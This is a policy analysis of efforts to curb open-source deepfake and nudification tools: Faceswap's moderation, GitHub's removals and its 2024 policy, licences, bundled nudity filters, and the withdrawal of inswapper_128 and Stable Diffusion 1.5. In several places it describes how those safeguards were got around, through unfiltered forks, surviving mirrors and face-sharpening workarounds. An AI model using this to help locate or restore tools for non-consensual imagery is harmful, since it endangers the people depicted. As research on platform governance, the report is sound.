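One participant disagreed about how useful restrictions would be, pointing out that people who want to make abusive pornography often have no interest in how the program works and "just want the end result". A restriction built into the code could therefore stop many of them, though very good programmers could remove it. Widder later called such a restriction a "speed bump" in the interview with the Open Source Initiative, and argued that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would make a real difference to the women affected.

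This is the friction argument again, and it has a weakness that the participant didn't mention. Once one skilled programmer removes the filter and uploads the result, others can find the altered copy without any programming skill. So the number of people a filter stops depends largely on how well known the unfiltered copy becomes. Mr. Deepfakes would have been an obvious place to advertise such a copy.

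The leader's fear that a filter would cause a fork is not convincing either. A filter would mainly have affected people making sexual videos, who were already breaking the community's rules in secret or getting help elsewhere. Film-makers and hobbyists would have had little reason to leave unless the filter often blocked innocent footage or slowed the program down. An unmoderated community also already existed, so leaving the filter out could not prevent one. None of this shows that a filter would have worked. The project never tried a technical restriction, so Widder and colleagues include such restrictions in a list of ideas for researchers to test.

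Faceswap's difficult installation did create some friction. The participant who favoured restrictions noted that users had to do "quite a bit of manual stuff" before they could start, and another contributor guessed that the leaders kept it this way on purpose to deter people with bad intentions. If so, they later abandoned that approach. The installer for version 3.0.0, which Gitpedia dates to December 2025, sets up all the other software Faceswap needs and adds a desktop shortcut. This makes the program easier to set up for artists and students, but also for people who want to abuse it.

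### Pressure from Google and GitHub

Other companies had more success in changing how the project operated. After news reports linked it with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub made its page visible only to signed-in users. Discord banned some of the project's members. Widder and colleagues learned of these measures from the project's leaders and don't give dates for them.

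One leader said that the project had published its statements in response to being delisted and blocked. He worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old issue threads, where users had publicly reported problems before he took charge. He also adopted a code of conduct, partly to defend the project's reputation and partly because GitHub required one before it would lift the login wall. Another leader recalled that they had all simply agreed on the statement: "We just all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts may be partly true, but outside pressure more clearly led to the code of conduct and the removal of the images, because these were tied to a specific demand or to the project's public image.

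Reputation seems to have mattered to the leaders even when misuse did not trouble them much. One said he wasn't naïve and wouldn't feel particularly bad if somebody used the software for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if a video went viral with the project's name attached. Leaders wanted people to find Faceswap without having to go through pornography first. Google and GitHub could pressure the leaders because the two companies controlled access to the audience the project wanted. An anonymous developer who didn't care about reputation, or whose users came from a pornographic site anyway, would have had much less to lose.

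The evidence that pressure changed the project's conduct is fairly good, although it comes from the leaders' own recollections. The study did not measure whether fewer people made sexual deepfakes as a result. The researchers did not count downloads, videos or victims, or compare use before and after the restrictions. Removing pornography from an issue thread makes that page less offensive and may stop it from attracting people with similar aims, but it leaves the program just as capable. A login requirement is also a weak barrier, since anyone can open a GitHub account.

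The restrictions may even have sent some users to a pornographic website. Someone who could not find Faceswap on Google might have given up, but might also have found DeepFaceLab, whose page would have directed them to Mr. Deepfakes. A Faceswap leader complained that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website for technical support but apparently hadn't faced the same treatment. Widder and colleagues found it unclear whether Faceswap had broken GitHub's content rules, and they recommend that platforms publish clear policies on harmful uses and enforce them consistently.

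## What happened when code hosts removed face-swap and nudification tools?

Until 2024, GitHub had no rule specifically for deepfake software and relied on its general ban on obscene content, which it applied to copies of DeepNude in 2019. In 2022, Google stopped people from training deepfakes on its free cloud computers. These measures did more to change how developers presented their tools than to make the tools unavailable.

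### DeepNude

DeepNude turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The free version printed a watermark over the picture, and a $50 version put a "FAKE" stamp in one corner. According to Cisco's *DeepNude is back*, the images could fool the human eye once someone removed these marks, though they would not have passed forensic analysis.

The news site Motherboard reported on DeepNude in June 2019, and its maker withdrew the app after four days on the market because of the public reaction. *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos* (Thalen, 2019) quotes the maker's explanation that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". The maker expected some copies to spread anyway but did not want to sell them. People who had already downloaded the app then made their own versions and put the code on GitHub, where others downloaded it.

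GitHub removed several of these copies by 9 July. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company did not search for such material but investigated reports of abuse. Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019) reproduces the rule GitHub applied, which prohibited pornographic content. That was an awkward basis for the decision, because a nudifier's code contains no pornography. One Slashdot reader asked whether GitHub would also have to remove an office suite, since people could use it to make porn. Another replied that DeepNude's only function was to undress people without their permission. The second reader gave a better reason for removal than GitHub's rule, which did not mention consent. GitHub now lists non-consensual intimate imagery in its rule on obscene content.

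Copies of the code stayed online. Someone in the Slashdot discussion posted a link to one on a peer-to-peer network, and another reader wrote that the ban had made him curious about software he would otherwise have ignored. Thalen reported that copies kept spreading on other sites. Copies also remained on GitHub. In April 2024 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American group that campaigns against pornography and sexual exploitation, complained to GitHub's chief executive that DeepNude's original code was still there. NCOSE's letter, *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), reported 54 nudification repositories in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024.

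NCOSE called this a 20% increase, but it is 26%. The number is a weak measure of abuse, because NCOSE got it by searching GitHub for the word "deepnude", which can also find abandoned projects and ones that don't work. Better evidence that the removal failed to end DeepNude's use comes from a 2020 investigation by the firm Sensity, which found a network of abuse centred on a DeepNude bot. NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* reports that, by the bot users' own account, 70% of their targets were private individuals.

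We can't tell from this evidence how many more people would have used DeepNude if its maker had kept selling it and GitHub had left the copies up. Buying an app is easier than finding code and getting it to run, so the withdrawal probably deterred some customers at first. That deterrent disappeared once other people turned the code into bots that anyone could use.

### Google Colab

Face-swap programs like DeepFaceLab needed hours of training on a good graphics card, which many users did not own. Motherboard reported in 2022 that a developer had made an offshoot of DeepFaceLab that ran on Google Colab, which lets people run programs on Google's computers, partly for free. Both this developer and DeepFaceLab's main developer, Perov, posted on the Mr. Deepfakes forums.

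Google banned training deepfakes on the free version of Colab that year. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* reports that DeepFaceLab and Faceswap had both run on the service until then. The same list of banned activities included cryptocurrency mining, which uses a lot of free hardware, so Google may have wanted to save money as well as prevent abuse. DeepFaceLab's developer doubted that the motive was ethical, according to The Decoder.

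A limit on computing power affects even people who already have the program, which is an advantage over removing code. Forking the code doesn't get around the limit, because a fork needs just as much computing power. But users could still buy a graphics card or pay for another service. The ban also affected film students and hobbyists just as much as people making sexual videos.

It is not clear how well Google enforced the ban. *Largest deepfake porn site shuts down forever* (Ars Technica, 2025) cites researchers who counted free access to Colab among the "most crucial components" for people making deepfakes. The researchers may have been describing the years after 2022, in which case many people were evading the ban, or earlier years, in which case Google had taken away something these people relied on. Nobody has published a count of how many of them gave up.

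Newer tools soon made this kind of restriction less important. Roop, a face-swap program that became popular in 2023, needs only one photo and no training, and it can run on an ordinary computer, though slowly.

### GitHub's 2024 policy

GitHub proposed its first rule on deepfake tools in April 2024 and invited comments until 20 May. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* mentioned the elections due that year, several prominent cases of fake sexual images, and the bills American legislators had introduced in response. The rule banned projects designed for making NCII or disinformation with synthetic media, and any that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so.

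GitHub based its approach to deepfakes on its rules for malware. It lets security researchers publish code that exploits software flaws, because defenders can learn from it, but it removes projects that people are using in active attacks. For deepfakes, the company wanted to keep research and general-purpose tools and remove those made for abuse.

The comparison with software exploits is reasonable for face-swap tools but weaker for nudifiers. When a researcher publishes an exploit, the software's maker can fix the flaw, and the exploit stops working on updated computers. No equivalent fix exists for someone whose photos are already online. Open code can help researchers build detectors, but a detector doesn't undo the harm to a person whose classmates have already shared a fake.

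Most commenters on GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* were critical. The best objection was that a policy covering every program that could make sexual deepfakes would ban Stable Diffusion and the many tools people had built around it, while a policy exempting them would still allow some of the most common means of making deepfakes. GitHub replied that it would keep general-purpose tools, as well as methods for removing a model's restrictions when developers published them for research. It still expected the rule to "significantly limit" the availability of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience".

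So GitHub judged projects by what their developers had designed them for, not by what the software could do. Judging capability would have been simpler, but it would have meant removing almost every face-swap tool and image generator on the site. A project's description, its links and the help its developers offer are better evidence of intent than its code, and GitHub's moderators can check them.

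One commenter pointed out that developers could get around such a test by marketing their tools as something else, much as shops sell sex toys as massagers. This is a real weakness, but a nudifier described as a photo editor is harder for beginners to find. The disguise would hinder app builders less, because they know what to look for and can advertise the finished product on other sites.

Another commenter accused GitHub of inconsistency. He wrote that he had reported programs for cheating in video games years earlier, and that GitHub had refused to act even though the programs had no honest use. He asked why it was now singling out AI. GitHub could have pointed out that sexual abuse is more serious than cheating in a game, but it replied only that it had received his feedback. A few commenters accepted the part of the rule about sexual images and objected mainly to the part about disinformation,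 which they considered too vague.

The policy took effect after the comment period. GitHub proposed a revision in autumn 2025, and the version in force in May 2026 adds child sexual abuse material and violent extremist propaganda but no longer lists disinformation. GitHub now also states that its moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains, which sites it links to and what kind of support its maintainers give. Faceswap and DeepFaceLab had differed on these points for years, so the newer wording addresses some of the complaints about unclear rules.

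### The campaign against GitHub

In 2023 and 2024, NCOSE put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" of companies it accuses of enabling sexual exploitation. In November 2023 it reported numerous repositories through GitHub's official form and followed up on each report a month later, but by April 2024 it had received only an automated reply. In a letter, NCOSE asked GitHub to ban repositories for sexual deepfakes, nudification and AI-generated pornography, to look for violations without waiting for reports, and to add protections for minors.

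NCOSE claimed credit for the new policy in *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* because GitHub had proposed it about a week after the 2024 list came out. Pressure on GitHub plausibly worked, since the timing fits and pressure from GitHub and Google had changed Faceswap's conduct. But GitHub was also responding to elections, news reports and pending laws, and NCOSE complained that the company never acknowledged its campaign. NCOSE also described the change as "quietly made", although GitHub had announced it on its blog and taken public comments for a month.

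GitHub did not adopt all of NCOSE's demands. A ban on all software for AI-generated pornography would also have covered images of invented adults, whereas GitHub's rule depends on whether a real person consented. NCOSE also treated Faceswap as a tool for making non-consensual sexual images, even though the project banned users for even discussing sexual content. GitHub's approach better distinguishes abuse from lawful use, but it gives moderators more to investigate.

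### What happened to DeepFaceLab

NCOSE wrote in its victory statement that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab. Ars Technica reported in May 2025 that anyone could still copy the program from GitHub. Both are probably correct, because they describe different months.

In May 2024, Perov wrote in the public discussion of the policy that GitHub was going to remove his project in three days. A GitHub employee answered that the company wanted to keep it "public and open source with a few modifications". GitHub's support staff confirmed to him that the main modification was removing the links to Mr. Deepfakes. Perov objected that the links led only to the site's forum. He also warned that such rules would drive researchers underground and leave nobody with the material to train detectors. He said he would now offer his latest improvement only to "VIP customers".

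Several later records help reconstruct what happened next, including star counts from the software indexes ecosyste.ms and SourcePulse. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like.

| Date | Event or record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | GitHub asks Perov to remove the links to Mr. Deepfakes |
| 12 July 2024 | ecosyste.ms records 46,283 stars and 10,383 forks, with the last change to the files in October 2023 |
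| 11 October 2024 | NCOSE states that GitHub has removed the project |
| 13 November 2024 | The owner archives the project, which makes it read-only |
| May 2025 | Ars Technica reports that people can still copy it |
| 2026 | SourcePulse counts 19,281 stars |

If the July record is right, Perov had not yet edited the page, so the links were probably still there two months after GitHub's request. Another list records a change to the project in November 2024, and DeepFaceLab's archived page no longer links to Mr. Deepfakes. Most likely, GitHub took the project down between July and October and restored it once Perov had removed the links. That would fit GitHub's usual practice, which *Appeals and other reinstatements* describes as often restoring access after a user removes the content that broke the rules.

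According to NCOSE's letter, GitHub suspended AUTOMATIC1111's popular interface for Stable Diffusion in late 2022 because it gave users access to add-ons for making sexual images of people who looked like minors. GitHub restored it in early 2023 after the project's developers removed the links to those add-ons. NCOSE found that people could still reach the links through GitHub, which keeps old versions of a project's pages.

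The star counts suggest an interruption, since a project doesn't normally lose 27,000 stars, but they don't prove that GitHub was responsible. GitHub erases stars when an owner makes a project private, so Perov might have hidden it himself. Neither explanation accounts for the 19,000 stars that remain. The project now gains about five a month, so it could hardly have regained that many from zero.

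GitHub's changes to DeepFaceLab's page therefore had little effect on access to the program. The page still offers the finished Windows version through a torrent and two storage sites, which GitHub doesn't control. Even if GitHub had removed the page permanently, those copies would have stayed online, along with more than 10,000 existing forks.

Removing the links may still have had some effect. Motherboard found in 2022 that DeepFaceLab's page linked to Mr. Deepfakes for its main guide and for datasets, and NCOSE listed GitHub among the top ten sources of visitors to Mr. Deepfakes in February 2024. Without the links, newcomers who only wanted to try face-swapping would no longer have reached a forum for sexual deepfakes by following the instructions, though people who already used the forum would not have needed the links. Nobody has published figures on how many visitors the forum lost.

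Perov's warning about research deserves some weight, but GitHub had offered to keep his code public, so the rule did not force him to restrict his new work to paying customers. If he did restrict it, fewer people could have misused it, but detector researchers would have had no sample to study.

### Projects that stayed up

WIRED reported in January 2025 that projects GitHub had banned were still available on the site. One likely reason is that GitHub relied on reports in 2019, and NCOSE's unanswered complaints show that reports didn't always lead to action. Forks make enforcement harder, because someone has to find and report each copy, which may have a different name.

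The policy's narrow scope also left the most popular tools in place. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) lists the top eight deepfake repositories on GitHub in December 2025. Six of them, including DeepFaceLab, Faceswap, roop and Deep-Live-Cam, swap faces, and the other two clone voices. GitHub may have been enforcing its policy as written, because all six face-swap tools have legitimate uses and it had promised to leave such tools alone. But someone who wants to put a former partner's face into a pornographic video can still get suitable software from GitHub, as long as its developers don't advertise it for that purpose.

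### Roop and ReActor

GitHub also pushed at least one developer to add a technical safeguard, something Faceswap's leaders had rejected as pointless. Gourieff adapted roop's extension for Stable Diffusion into a new tool called ReActor (*sd-webui-reactor*), but left out roop's filter against nude images. GitHub later removed ReActor, and Gourieff brought it back with a new filter, added "to not violate GitHub rules". An unfiltered copy is available on another code host.

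SourcePulse's *sd-webui-reactor-sfw* describes a filtered version with a built-in nudity detector. A programmer can remove the detector, as with any filter in open-source code. The detector also can't recognise consent, so it would block a performer who wants to hide her face in her own sexual videos but allow a humiliating fake in which the victim is clothed.

One of Faceswap's leaders predicted that if he restricted the program, someone would publish an unrestricted fork and everyone would move there. ReActor is the closest thing we have to a test of that prediction. An unrestricted copy of ReActor did appear, but we don't know how many users moved to it. The filtered version has 263 stars on SourcePulse and the original had 243 forks in June 2024, but we can't compare these numbers directly because stars and forks measure different things.

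DeepFaceLab had between four and five stars for every fork in July 2024. If ReActor had a similar ratio, a rough estimate for its 243 forks would be 1,100 stars, about four times as many as the filtered version has. That might mean that most users did not follow Gourieff to the filtered version. But a project that returns under a new name starts again with no stars, and many users may have switched to other software for unrelated reasons. Download counts for the filtered and unfiltered copies would be better evidence than stars.

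The filter still has some use even though an unfiltered copy exists. People who find ReActor through GitHub get the filtered version unless they look for the other one, and curious beginners are the least likely to look. Anyone who does look can get it with little extra effort.

Roop, ReActor and many similar tools depend on the same ready-made weights, inswapper_128. Hugging Face has disabled at least one copy of these weights at their author's request. Removing shared weights could in principle affect many tools at once, whereas GitHub had to deal with ReActor separately.

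### What GitHub's figures leave out

GitHub publishes a lot of data about its moderation, but not enough to show how it enforces its deepfake policy. Its *Transparency Center* reported 30,371 disabled projects and 8,829 hidden accounts, apparently for 2024. These totals combine violations of all its acceptable-use rules except those on spam, phishing and malware. They don't show how many of the projects were nudifiers, how many were forks of the same program, or how many came back after an edit.

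GitHub's April 2026 *Developer policy update* announced full-year figures for 2025 and clearer charts of abuse-related restrictions, but included no numbers on NCII. ecosyste.ms lists categories for GitHub's public data files, including government requests, copyright and appeals, but none for synthetic media.

GitHub is much more open about copyright takedowns. It processed 2,661 takedown notices in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. GitHub publishes the valid notices in a repository, so researchers can look up which project a film company wanted removed and check whether copies are still online. A similar list of banned nudifiers would be risky, because people could use it to search for them. GitHub could avoid this by publishing only statistics, such as the number of nudification projects it removed, how long each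 had been online, and how many copies it found afterwards.

Even those totals would measure availability rather than abuse. Most customers of a nudification app never visit GitHub, so removing a repository affects them only if it stops someone from building or updating the app. A developer who downloaded the code before GitHub removed it can keep running the service from that copy. To estimate the effect on misuse, researchers would need to know which services depend on code from GitHub and whether their owners could replace it, which the services don't disclose.

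Removing models after publication has the same drawback. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined links that users of the forum 4chan had shared to AI models for making sexual content. Nearly all led to one archive, and 63% of the models shared through it had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available for download. The archive exists to preserve removed models, so the share would be lower for models in general. Still, people who lost access to a model on one site could often get it from another.

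## What can developers control after release?

A code host can remove a project only from its own site, but the project's developers own the copyright in the code and can set conditions that apply to every copy. They can also ship a filter with a model, or stop offering the model. These controls have had the most effect on businesses that wanted to stay within the law, and the least on people who already had the files.

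### What licences allow

A software licence is permission from the copyright owner, usually with conditions. Faceswap's leaders thought the GPL left them unable to act against misuse. It requires people who pass the program on to supply the source code and keep the same licence. It sets no conditions on running the program and doesn't allow them to add any. If someone receives a program under the GPL's current version and adds a ban on pornography, later users may remove the ban.

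A small file-sharing project, ccBitTorrent, shows how badly the GPL combines with limits on use. Its documentation presents a second licence that adds a list of forbidden purposes to the GPL. But the GPL lets users distribute modified versions and the second licence doesn't, so users can't tell what they're allowed to do.

InsightFace, the project behind the face-swapping model inswapper_128, licenses its code and its models separately. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it, for profit or not. According to InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI*, the trained models are free only for non-commercial research, and businesses must buy a licence. Programs that other developers built on these models therefore carry more than one licence. Roop's developers warned users that the face-swap program's own licence did not cover the models it relied on.

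A non-commercial licence isn't designed to prevent abuse. The terms for inswapper_128 allow only non-commercial research, so a site that sold face-swapped pornography made with it would break both conditions. A teenager who made one fake of a classmate for free would break only the research condition. The terms for a later model, given in InsightFace's *inswapper 512 live*, allow "academic use or personal testing", so the same teenager could claim to be testing that model.

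Behavioural-use licences ban harmful purposes directly. The best-known are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with one called OpenRAIL-M, which is reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, an index of software licences. The licence lets anyone use, sell or modify the model except for a list of banned purposes, and anyone who publishes a modified version must pass on at least the same bans. The bans on breaking the law, exploiting minors, and harassing or defaming people would cover most NCII, though the list doesn't name it.

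| Terms | Example | Commercial use | Making NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL or MIT | The code of Faceswap (GPL) and InsightFace (MIT) | Allowed | Not restricted |
| Non-commercial research | inswapper_128 | Needs a separate licence | Forbidden, but only because it isn't research |
| Academic use or personal testing | InsightFace's 512-pixel model | Forbidden | Unclear |
| OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Allowed | Mostly forbidden, as illegal or as harassment |

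Some licences use broader wording. The licence for one application on GitHub lists banned uses and also says that people may use the software "only for lawful purposes". That clause gives the copyright owner a further ground for complaint only where making NCII is illegal.

The license of FaceFusion, a popular successor to Roop, is harder to determine. LinuxLinks, a software directory, lists it as the Affero GPL, which can't forbid any use, while the project's README lists a RAIL. Which license applies would matter in court, but the developers mostly rely on the program itself to enforce their ban on NSFW content. The *FAQ* says the program stops after analysing some videos because the developers "don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations".

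### Who can enforce a licence

Only the copyright owner can sue over a breach of the licence. The person in a fake image can't enforce it because she is not a party to it, although she may have a stronger claim under privacy law or a law against non-consensual intimate imagery. Even the owner might lose, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, which a computer sets during training.

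Before suing, the owner would also have to learn of the breach. These models run on the user's own machine, and a finished image rarely shows which copy of which model made it. Even if the owner identified the user, a lawsuit would be expensive and the defendant might be a schoolchild with no money. According to its preamble, OpenRAIL-M includes its restrictions so that the licensor can enforce them if someone misuses the model. It also gives the licensor a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise". But a developer cannot reach an ordinary weights file once someone has downloaded it.

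It is unclear whether any licensor has used such a clause against someone who made NCII. The disputes over inswapper_128 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 described below concerned copying and ownership, and the complaints went to the sites hosting the models.

Licences have more influence over businesses that expect scrutiny from lawyers, investors or customers. In *Commercial authorization request for IP-Adapter-FaceID with licensed InsightFace models*, a developer whose image-generation service had not yet launched asked permission to use an add-on that makes a generator draw a particular face. The add-on's code was free for commercial use, but its weights were for research only because they depended on InsightFace's models. The developer could have used the weights anyway and probably gone unnoticed for some time.

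People who run nudifiers are less likely to ask. Their businesses already depend on images that are illegal in many places, so breaching a licence adds little to their risk. A licence could still help against them indirectly, since a hosting company can act on a copyright complaint without judging whether the person in a picture consented. But the model's owner would have to know which model the service runs and care enough to complain.

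Licence terms also get lost when people copy files. One copy of inswapper_128 that was still on Hugging Face in 2026 had an MIT label, which would allow any use. Another had the same label above a description that limited the model to non-commercial research. Neither uploader had the right to change the terms, but a beginner who read only the label would think the model could be used for anything.

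### Filters that come with a model

A filter acts when someone makes an image, so it doesn't depend on a court. Stable Diffusion's first versions came with a checker, a separate model that examines each finished picture. It converts the picture to a list of numbers, compares that list with stored lists that represent sexual concepts, and replaces the picture with a black one if the match is close enough. The generator works without the checker, so anyone who writes a program around the generator can leave the checker out.

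Therefore, it is mostly the developers of these programs, not the users, who decide whether the checker is kept. Beginners will probably keep the checker if their program includes it, and may never know it existed if the program doesn't. If the developer of a commercial nudifier leaves it out, none of the customers encounter it.

Face-swap developers used filters in the same way. Roop's developers wrote in the README that they had taken measures against nudity, and FaceFusion stops before finishing a sexual video. Like ReActor's filter, these check for nudity but can't detect whether the people shown consented.

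The original developer can't repair a bundled filter in copies that people have already downloaded, either. If Stable Diffusion's developers found a kind of abusive image that the checker missed, they could publish a better version, but people would have to choose to install it, and those making abusive images would have no reason to. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the filter for every user at once, and users can't remove it because they never have the files. Limits trained into the weights, which developers must choose before release, are harder to remove than a separate checker, but they are also part of the files that users download.

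### How inswapper_128 spread

InsightFace began as a project for recognising and analysing faces, maintained mainly by Jia Guo and Jiankang Deng. It put a face-swapping demo online in September 2022. On 28 November 2022 it released code that let programmers swap a face with a single line, using the pretrained model inswapper_128. The model takes in and produces faces 128 pixels square.

On 1 April 2023, four months after the release, InsightFace moved the demonstration to a bot on Discord. In an early notice on the swapper's page, it said that the code example was "temporarily removed" and asked visitors to use the Discord version. By August 2024, InsightFace (2024) had replaced this with a notice that the model and its demonstration code were "no longer maintained", and it recommended its own product, Picsi.Ai, for higher resolution. Neither notice gave a reason, and the page still included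 instructions for installing the old model.

The model became popular only after this retreat had begun. Roop, the best-known program to use it, was first described on 28 May 2023, eight weeks after the move to Discord. It was advertised as requiring "No dataset, no training" (Roop, 2023). ecosyste.ms lists the project with about 30,500 stars and 6,900 forks. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025) credits the availability of inswapper_128 with sparking Roop, ReActor and FaceFusion, which it says "lowered barriers to entry". Their developers could keep using the model without InsightFace's support as long as they had one working copy of the file.

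Roop's author later tried to step away as well. By 1 June 2023 he had published a disclaimer requiring users to get consent from the people whose faces they used and not to hide that a video was a deepfake when they posted it. In July and August 2023, while he was taking a break, a developer with access to the project added what he called "a problematic video" to its documentation. Nobody told him for two weeks. He called it a breach of trust and wrote, in a notice preserved in a fork of Roop, that he had neither the interest nor the time to oversee software "with such ethical issues". In the same notice, he told users that they could keep using the program but that it would receive no more updates. Other developers continued with ReActor and FaceFusion, so maintained tools were still available.

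### What removing the weights achieved

By May 2024, Hugging Face had disabled a copy of inswapper_128 on an account that described itself as unofficial. Hugging Face wrote in its notice that it did so because the model's author had asked for the removal and because InsightFace's original page did not license anyone to redistribute the weights. The notice doesn't mention deepfakes or abuse. InsightFace could use copyright against the copy because it had never permitted redistribution.

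Other copies of inswapper_128 stayed online, including the two with MIT labels and one in a collection of face-swap models uploaded in 2026. The collection's owner published the model despite correctly listing it as restricted to non-commercial research. Exact copies of a file have the same digital fingerprint, so Hugging Face could have searched its site for duplicates of the one it disabled. Since the others stayed online, the evidence suggests that Hugging Face either didn't look for them or didn't think the author's request covered them.

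Commercial hosts were more careful. RunDiffusion, which rents out computers with image-making programs already installed, stopped supplying inswapper_128 because of "licensing and commercial usage restrictions". It told customers who wanted to use the model for business to contact InsightFace. But it also assured customers that face swapping "remains fully supported" and published a guide to uploading their own copy of the model, which let them run the same swaps on its computers.

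That step might deter a curious beginner who expected the program to work immediately, but it would not deter anyone willing to follow a guide. It doesn't affect people who run the model at home, because their copies work without an account, a licence check or a connection to InsightFace. We don't know how many people gave up, because neither company has published figures on use before and after the change.

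### Why InsightFace kept its better models

FaceFusion's developers say that InsightFace withheld its high-resolution models for ethical reasons, but InsightFace's notices do not confirm this. In *Faceoff*, a hobby developer who blogs as The Big Laskowski explains the decision differently, saying that the demonstration attracted so many spammers on GitHub that the team moved to Discord, where it had more control.

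The non-commercial licence, at least, was not a response to face-swap abuse. In January 2022, ten months before InsightFace released the swapping code, the documentation for version 0.6 of its software already applied the licence to every trained model. The same restriction covers the face datasets the team used to train its models, which may be one reason for the licence. Another possible reason is that InsightFace sells commercial licences for its face-recognition models.

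Commercial interest also explains the later steps better than safety does. InsightFace's *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* still calls inswapper_128 "the de facto standard for open-source face swapping", includes sample code for running it, and offers commercial licenses for it. A company that had stopped maintaining a model mainly because people abused it would be unlikely to advertise it this way. Directing users to Picsi.Ai, however, makes sense for a company with a better product to sell.

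Still, the arrangement gives InsightFace control over its newer models. It does not offer the weights of the two best, Dax and Evi, for download, so business customers can use them only by sending images to the company's servers. InsightFace reviews each customer's intended use and says it will refuse harmful or illegal uses. If a customer lies, the company can cut off access, which it could not do with inswapper_128. We don't know how many applicants it has refused or how closely it watches the ones it accepts.

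InsightFace also presents safeguards as good business. It advises customers to mark images as synthetic, give people a way to report abuse and keep enough records to investigate it. It warns that services that treat these measures as an afterthought tend to stall during a client's legal review. Commercial and ethical motives may therefore lead to the same decision, but only the commercial motive explains why the company still promotes the old model.

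InsightFace has less control over consumers. Picsi.Ai's apps for iPhones and Macs swap faces in live video on the user's own device. The review policy covers licences and access to the company's servers, but not each person who installs an app. In 2026 InsightFace also released a desktop program for testing its software. According to InsightFace, the program's face-swap mode works only if the user supplies a suitable model, and users need permission for both the model and the faces. The program processes everything locally, so InsightFace depends on users to follow those conditions.

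### How outsiders narrowed the gap

Keeping the better models on company servers made them scarcer. The person who uploaded one of the mislabelled copies of inswapper_128 apologised for offering only the "old, low-resolution version" because the newer one was "gated behind a discord bot". A 512×512-pixel face has sixteen times as many pixels as a 128×128 one, so the difference is easy to see in a close-up.

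Users found partial substitutes. The Big Laskowski combined inswapper_128 with programs that sharpen blurred faces and reported much better results. FaceFusion added a "pixel boost" option to get around the model's resolution limit. Sharpening programs add plausible detail that was not in the swapped face, so the result can look crisp without resembling the victim more closely. The imperfect likeness may not matter much to the victim, since even crude early deepfakes did serious harm.

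Other developers trained replacements. On 28 October 2024, almost two years after InsightFace released its swapping code, a programmer started ReSwapper to reproduce InsightFace's inswapper_128 model. The project includes trained weights and training code, according to RepositoryStats' *somanchiu / ReSwapper*. It uses the Affero GPL, so its authors can't forbid any use of the code. A copy of ReSwapper's page compares its images with inswapper_128's after about 430,000 and 1,020,000 rounds of training. The comparison shows only a few chosen faces, so it doesn't measure how often ReSwapper matches inswapper_128.

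ReSwapper matters more as a precedent than as a tool. Outsiders attempted a replacement without InsightFace publishing its training method, and anyone can now build on their code. But few people seem to have adopted it. pt-edge, another software index, recorded 222 stars and 25 forks in April 2026 and no changes since June 2025, compared with roughly 30,500 stars for Roop. Most users had little reason to want an imitation while so many copies of inswapper_128 were still available. If InsightFace had removed every copy, ReSwapper might have attracted far more users and volunteers.

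Around the middle of 2025, FaceFusion's developers went beyond reproduction and uploaded their own "hyperswap" models, which anyone can download from FaceFusion's *models-3.3.0*. These work at 256 pixels square, four times as many pixels as inswapper_128, and appeared less than three years after it. We don't know whether hyperswap matches Dax or Evi, because resolution is only one part of quality and nobody has published an independent comparison. InsightFace's decision probably delayed public access to better face swapping, but we can't say by how much, because other developers might have taken just as long if the company had never entered the field.

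### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had funded the work, quickly asked for its removal. In a discussion on the site titled *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee explained that Stability considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the model as disputed and asked both companies to comment in public, but Stability's lawyers then withdrew the removal request. Nobody in the exchange was trying to prevent abuse, and removing the model would have done little to prevent it, since its close predecessor had been free to download since August.

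Runway removed it nearly two years later, at the end of August 2024. By then Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who had found child abuse material in LAION-5B, welcomed the cleaned version released that week and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

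IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the question of why Runway removed an image generator. Runway said it had carried out a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. The timing makes pressure from researchers and journalists a plausible reason, but companies also retire old models, and we can't establish Runway's motive from its brief statement.

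By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a community account on Hugging Face was offering the same model under nearly the same name. The model's page later showed 2.36 million downloads. The account also offered the inpainting version, which is better suited to faking nudity in an existing photo and was listed at 476,000 downloads. Download counts don't measure how many people used the model, let alone how many made NCII, but these figures show that it remained in heavy use.

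The interruption was brief even for people who didn't know about the new copy. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user of Hugging Face's forum who was preparing to fine-tune the model found Runway's page gone and asked for help. Someone replied with the name of the replacement. Another user had put up a separate mirror, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as a duplicate of the deprecated original.

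These copies were lawful under OpenRAIL-M, which bans harmful uses but gives everyone permanent permission to redistribute the model if they pass on the restrictions. Runway therefore had no obvious copyright complaint against the new uploads. InsightFace had one against copies of inswapper_128 because it had never granted that permission. A developer who wants to be able to recall a model would have to withhold redistribution rights, and would lose much of what makes open release useful to researchers and small companies.

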